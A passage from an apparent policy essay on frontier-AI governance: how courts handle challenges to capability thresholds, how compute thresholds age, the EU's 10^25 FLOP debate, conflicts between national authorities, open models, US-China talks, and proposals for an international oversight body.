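| Suspend the ruling until judgment | The challenger may release its model, so rivals have less reason to hold back | The public, if the ruling was right |
| Keep the ruling in force until judgment | The threshold stays in place | The developer, if the ruling was wrong |
| Annul the ruling, but delay the effect | The threshold stays in place until the authority replaces it or time runs out | The developer, which has won but must wait |

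A stay harms coordination most when it applies to only one developer. Rivals would remain bound by the threshold while that developer sold a similar model, and they would quickly ask for their own stays. If the judge suspended the ruling for all comparable models, developers would at least be treated equally, but no common restraint would apply until the case was decided. A narrower order could suspend a ban on sales while keeping duties to test and monitor the model, so competitors could still rely on one another to take basic precautions.

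Keeping the ruling in force during a challenge helps coordination but harms a developer that turns out to be right. Fast proceedings reduce that harm. ByteDance's proceedings took eight months and Anthropic's took 200 days. Both were quick for major litigation, but either would use up more than half the commercial life of a model that sells for a year.

A delayed annulment works well when the authority has made a procedural mistake that it can correct. Developers know the existing threshold applies for now, and when it might change. American courts can do something similar by sending a decision back to an agency without cancelling it. They consider how serious the mistake was and how much disruption cancellation would cause. In one environmental case, a federal appeals court left a decision in place because cancelling it could have caused regional blackouts.

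Judge Lin refused to do this for Anthropic. She distinguished earlier cases in which the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors, and noted that the government had shown no harm during five months under her injunction. The second point was reasonable for a supplier the department had used for two years, but it would be much weaker for a model that might cause a rare catastrophe. If releasing a model carried a steady 5% annual risk of disaster, there would still be about a 98% chance of five months without one.

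A delayed annulment may be almost useless to a developer challenging a ban on a single model. If the 12-month transition from the Meta and TikTok cases applied to a model that would sell for only 12 months, the developer would lose all its sales despite winning its case. Courts could avoid this by keeping the general threshold in force for everyone while ordering the authority to reconsider the disputed model within a few weeks.

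## Changing a threshold and reconciling several authorities

A threshold can go out of date even if no one challenges it, because a level of ability that alarmed officials when they chose it may be ordinary a year later. A threshold that never changes will end up covering the wrong models, but if the authority changes it often, developers can't be sure which version their competitors are planning around.

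### How fast a threshold ages

Suppose the best models can complete 10-hour tasks half the time, and this task length doubles every four months. If an authority sets its threshold at 40 hours, the best models will reach it after two doublings, or eight months.

Official procedures are slow compared with the pace of AI progress. After an EU designation, a developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment. If the best models improve twofold every four months, they would improve by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in that time. A model that was among the most advanced when the Commission designated it could be far behind before its developer may ask for a reassessment.

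Compute thresholds age differently, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If efficiency triples every year, a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today will in two years need only

10^25 / 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

If training efficiency grows sixfold every year, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today could be matched in two years with 10^25 / 6^2, or about 2.8 × 10^23. The EU's presumption, which is set at 10^25, would then miss models as capable as some that it covers now. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that better data and new model designs also raise ability without extra compute.

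These calculations support lowering the threshold, but most people who want to change the EU's threshold want to raise it, because so many models cross it. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028. They expected the total computing power used for AI to grow about fourfold a year, and divided it among large and small models in the proportions of 2017 to 2023. Their database includes only notable models, so the true number could be higher, although some of the models won't be on sale in Europe.

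The two camps disagree about what the threshold should mark. A threshold that marks a fixed level of danger should fall as training methods improve, while one that marks the most advanced models should rise as those models grow. The AI Act does not make clear which purpose applies. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds in light of "algorithmic improvements", but also so that they "reflect the state of the art".

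### How often to change it

Developers hold back partly because they expect their rivals to do the same, and changing a threshold can weaken that expectation for a while. A rival with a nearly finished model may argue that the old threshold should still apply to that model, and other developers don't know whether the authority will agree.

An expected change to a threshold can do harm before it happens. A developer that has trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP has little reason to build up a safety team to comply with the EU's rules if it thinks the Commission will soon raise the threshold to 10^26.

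A simple model shows the trade-off. Let T be the number of months between changes, a the monthly cost that each month of ageing adds, and k the cost of the disruption from one change. The threshold is T/2 months old on average, so the average cost per month is

aT/2 + k/T,

which is lowest when T = √(2k/a).

If a = 1 and k = 18, the authority should change the threshold every six months. If faster progress makes the threshold age four times as fast (a = 4), the best interval only halves, to three months. It also falls to three months if a stays at 1 and the authority reduces the disruption to k = 4.5. An authority that reduces disruption by making its changes easy to predict can therefore change the threshold more often.

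### Four ways to update a threshold

If reviews are scheduled, developers know when the threshold might change. Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI’s comments on the Draft Report*, recommend regular reviews with a set procedure, run by a named body with enough data and expertise. They also recommend a statutory purpose clause to limit how far the threshold can move. For example, updates could cover only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase a specified harm. Developers could then predict the range of possible changes as well as the date. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed, had no such procedure and adjusted its threshold only for inflation.

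The EU can change a threshold through a delegated act, which lets the Commission amend details of a law without the full legislative process. This is faster than passing a new law and lets the Commission react to events. But the Commission also chooses the timing, so developers have to guess when a change will come.

Indexing ties the threshold to the best current models. Kumar and Manning examined a rule that would cover every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, so the regulator's workload would stay roughly level.

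Indexing has a drawback for safety, however. If the largest training run grew from 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, the threshold would rise from 10^25 to 10^26, and a model trained with 5 × 10^25 would no longer be covered, even though it would be just as dangerous. The "state of the art" test in the leaked American framework has the same weakness. Developers also can't calculate the threshold themselves if the largest run is a competitor's secret. The authority could solve this problem by announcing the figure once a year.

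The authority could instead keep the threshold and update a list of named models, adding dangerous ones below the threshold and removing harmless ones above it. The AI Act partly works this way, through designations and rebuttals. A list leaves no doubt about the models on it, but the developer of a new model can predict how it will be treated only from the authority's reasons for earlier decisions.

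| Method | Can developers predict when it will change? | Can they predict the new threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled review | Yes | Roughly, if a purpose clause limits the options |
| Delegated act | No, unless the authority commits to a date | Only from drafts and consultations |
| Indexing to the best models | Yes, if the authority announces it yearly | Partly, from the size of recent training runs |
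| Fixed line with a movable list | The line doesn't change, but the list can at any time | Yes for the line, but less so for the list |

It is probably best to combine a scheduled review of the figure with a list for urgent cases. The authority could then use the list to deal with one surprising model between reviews, without changing the threshold for everyone. This judgement rests on theory, since no regulator has used these methods on AI models long enough to compare them.

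### The argument over 10^25

The EU has been discussing its compute threshold since before the rules took effect. In January 2025, France asked the Commission to update it by that August (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025, *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*). By July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). One submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, requested a threshold of 10^26.

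Like governments and industry, independent experts who had helped write the risk-related parts of the Code of Practice called for a higher threshold, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025).

Pinsent Masons reads Article 51(3) as a legal duty to update the threshold when necessary. But the article sets no date, and the Commission has been slow to decide. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold as a priority for the year and ranked the criteria for systemic risk as less urgent. That order seems backwards, because compute is only a stand-in for the risks that the criteria describe.

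In April 2026, the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass it within months (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission does not appear to have published a proposal since, so the threshold remains 10^25.

Raising the threshold to 10^26 would help only temporarily. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, far more than the 30 or so that were above 10^25 when they wrote. The Commission would soon face the same complaints, so it would do better to announce a timetable for future changes along with any new figure.

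### When one country's ruling applies everywhere

A developer that sells in several countries may face several thresholds. If it can tell its users apart, it can obey each authority in that authority's territory. In June, Anthropic couldn't tell its users apart, so an American order about foreigners also shut out Americans. Even a good nationality check might not have been enough. A check that is right 99.9% of the time would still misclassify 1,000 out of a million users, and each foreigner it let through could be a violation.

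The June order was unusually hard to contain because it depended on nationality. Companies can identify which country a user is in much more easily than the user's nationality, using billing addresses and internet connections. If the European Commission ordered a developer to withdraw a model, the developer would probably withdraw it only in Europe.

Required safeguards are more likely to spread to other markets. Suppose Europe requires a safeguard that would reduce a developer's sales elsewhere by $5 million a year, and maintaining a separate version without it would cost $8 million a year. The developer would sell the safer version everywhere. If the lost sales came to $12 million, it would keep two versions.

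When the strictest ruling applies worldwide, each extra authority adds a chance of a mistaken restriction. If three authorities each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly restricting a safe model, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. But a dangerous model goes unrestricted only if all three miss it. If each has an independent 20% chance of missing it, the chance that they all do is 0.2^3, or 0.8%. Authorities use similar evidence, so both effects would be weaker in practice.

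Competitors can still coordinate under several authorities if the strictest threshold is public and they all sell in the country that sets it. They would plan around that threshold and ignore the others. This fails if the strictest threshold is classified, as the American one may be, or if a competitor can do without that market.

The June order also showed other countries how much they depend on American AI. At that month's G7 summit, French President Emmanuel Macron raised the problem at a lunch with President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. According to National Law Review, he argued that an American power to "turn off the switch" overnight would hurt both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it.

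Customers who share this worry have few alternatives. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop the most advanced models. Many national AI projects start from an American or Chinese model, so they still face some of the legal risk they were meant to avoid. Singapore's project, for example, moved to Alibaba's Qwen.

### Open models and developers abroad

A developer can't recall a model's weights after publishing them. An authority can order the developer to take down the official download, but existing copies will keep working on other people's computers, in any country. A ruling can delay the publication of an open model but can do little afterwards.

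In mid-2026, Chinese models, many of them open, processed about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, according to National Law Review. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, and low prices probably attracted many of them to Chinese models before the June order. But the figure shows that customers who lose access to an American model have alternatives.

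The lag between closed and open models limits how long a ruling on closed models is useful. In May, the US testing body CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the leading models. In July, it found Z.AI's GLM-5.2 comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. If those lags continue, a threshold at the level of today's best closed model will keep that ability from the public for only about six to eight months, until an open model provides it. Defenders can use that time to fix security flaws. After that, the restriction mostly reduces sales for the closed model's developer. CAISI compared general ability, so the lag in hacking ability could be longer or shorter.

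An authority's power over a foreign developer depends largely on what the developer wants from the authority's country. The Commission can fine a Chinese company that sells in Europe or order its product off the market. Releasing a model under an open licence doesn't prevent this, and, as Arab 48 notes, even developers of open models without systemic risk still have copyright duties. The threat is much weaker if a developer has no European business and Europeans download its model from a site abroad.

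The United States has tried to extend its authority abroad through chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of closed models, but not open ones, trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It applied even to models trained abroad if the data centre was built with American-origin chips.

In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the rule and wouldn't enforce it. But more than a year later, National Law Review found that the text was still in the regulations and that Commerce could revive it without notice. Foreign developers therefore can't assume the threshold is either in force or abolished, which makes it a poor focal point.

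### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Any common threshold for the leading developers would need the agreement of the United States and China. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Washington in late September 2026. Axios reported that the US government then announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. In its statement, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

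The channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But discussing incidents doesn't give developers a shared threshold. Neither government has publicly agreed to accept the other's rulings, so an American developer still has no official assurance that a Chinese competitor will stop at the same threshold.

### Sharing tests or sharing rulings

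Authorities could reduce conflicts through mutual recognition, under which each accepts some of the others' work. The easier version is to accept one another's test results. Suppose American and European testers each run a model 100 times on the same simulated attack, under the same conditions, and each sees 60 successes. Each tester's 95% confidence interval for the true success rate starts just below 50%, so neither can conclude that the rate is above 50%. Pooling their results gives 120 successes in 200 runs and an interval of about 53% to 67%, which is entirely above 50%. Each authority could then apply its own threshold to the shared result.

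If authorities accepted one another's rulings, decisions would be more consistent, and developers would face only one for each model. But developers would also have a reason to take each model to the most lenient authority, and a government would have to give up the power to restrict a model it considered dangerous if a foreign agency had cleared it. European officials would find it hard to accept the NSA's rulings while its test and threshold are secret.

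### Proposals for an international body

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It proposes that UN members consider creating a body to write common standards, help check that developers follow them, and convene governments whenever a model passes a defined capability threshold. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed it, including those of Germany, Canada and the European Commission. The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list.

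The call is not binding and doesn't specify where the thresholds should be. Its sponsors also hadn't settled on what form the institution should take. Stubb preferred something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but wanted to keep other options open in case people rejected the idea because of the IAEA's connection to the UN. Støre hoped the smaller G7 and G20 groups would take it up (DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*).

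Belfield (2024) sets out an older and more detailed plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. An international agency would check whether each country regulated its own developers properly, and countries without a certified regulatory system could not import advanced AI chips. He thinks this could work because many of the steps in making these chips can each be done by only one to three companies in the world, whereas even specialised nuclear goods have at least six manufacturers.

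Inspectors could look for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that didn't respond in time might be busy with an undeclared model. The inspectors would learn whether the chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

Verification gets harder as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls 36-fold in two years, so inspectors would have to find much smaller data centres. Belfield accepts that major algorithmic advances, or ways of spreading training across many sites, would weaken his plan. Chip inspections measure only computation. To rule on a model's abilities, the agency would have to test the model, and a government that used it for its own hacking would be reluctant to allow that.

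*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several civil society groups and researchers told EU leaders that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to check claims about compute and test results. They also asked it to support a Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed.

The objection about sovereignty is harder to answer with better technology. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the US government opposes international regulation and that Trump has called the existential risks of AI a "hoax". European officials hoped that his party's losses in the November midterm elections would make an agreement more likely, though Commission President Ursula von der Leyen expected talks with Congress to take time. Smaller countries might also doubt Belfield's plan. It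 builds on American chip controls, so a country that joined to avoid relying on the US for access to models could end up relying on it for chips.

A body that only ran tests and published the results would require governments to give up much less. It couldn't make the United States or China restrict a model. But if the countries behind the September call agreed to treat its findings as grounds for closing their markets, a developer that ignored the body would risk losing customers in all those countries at once.
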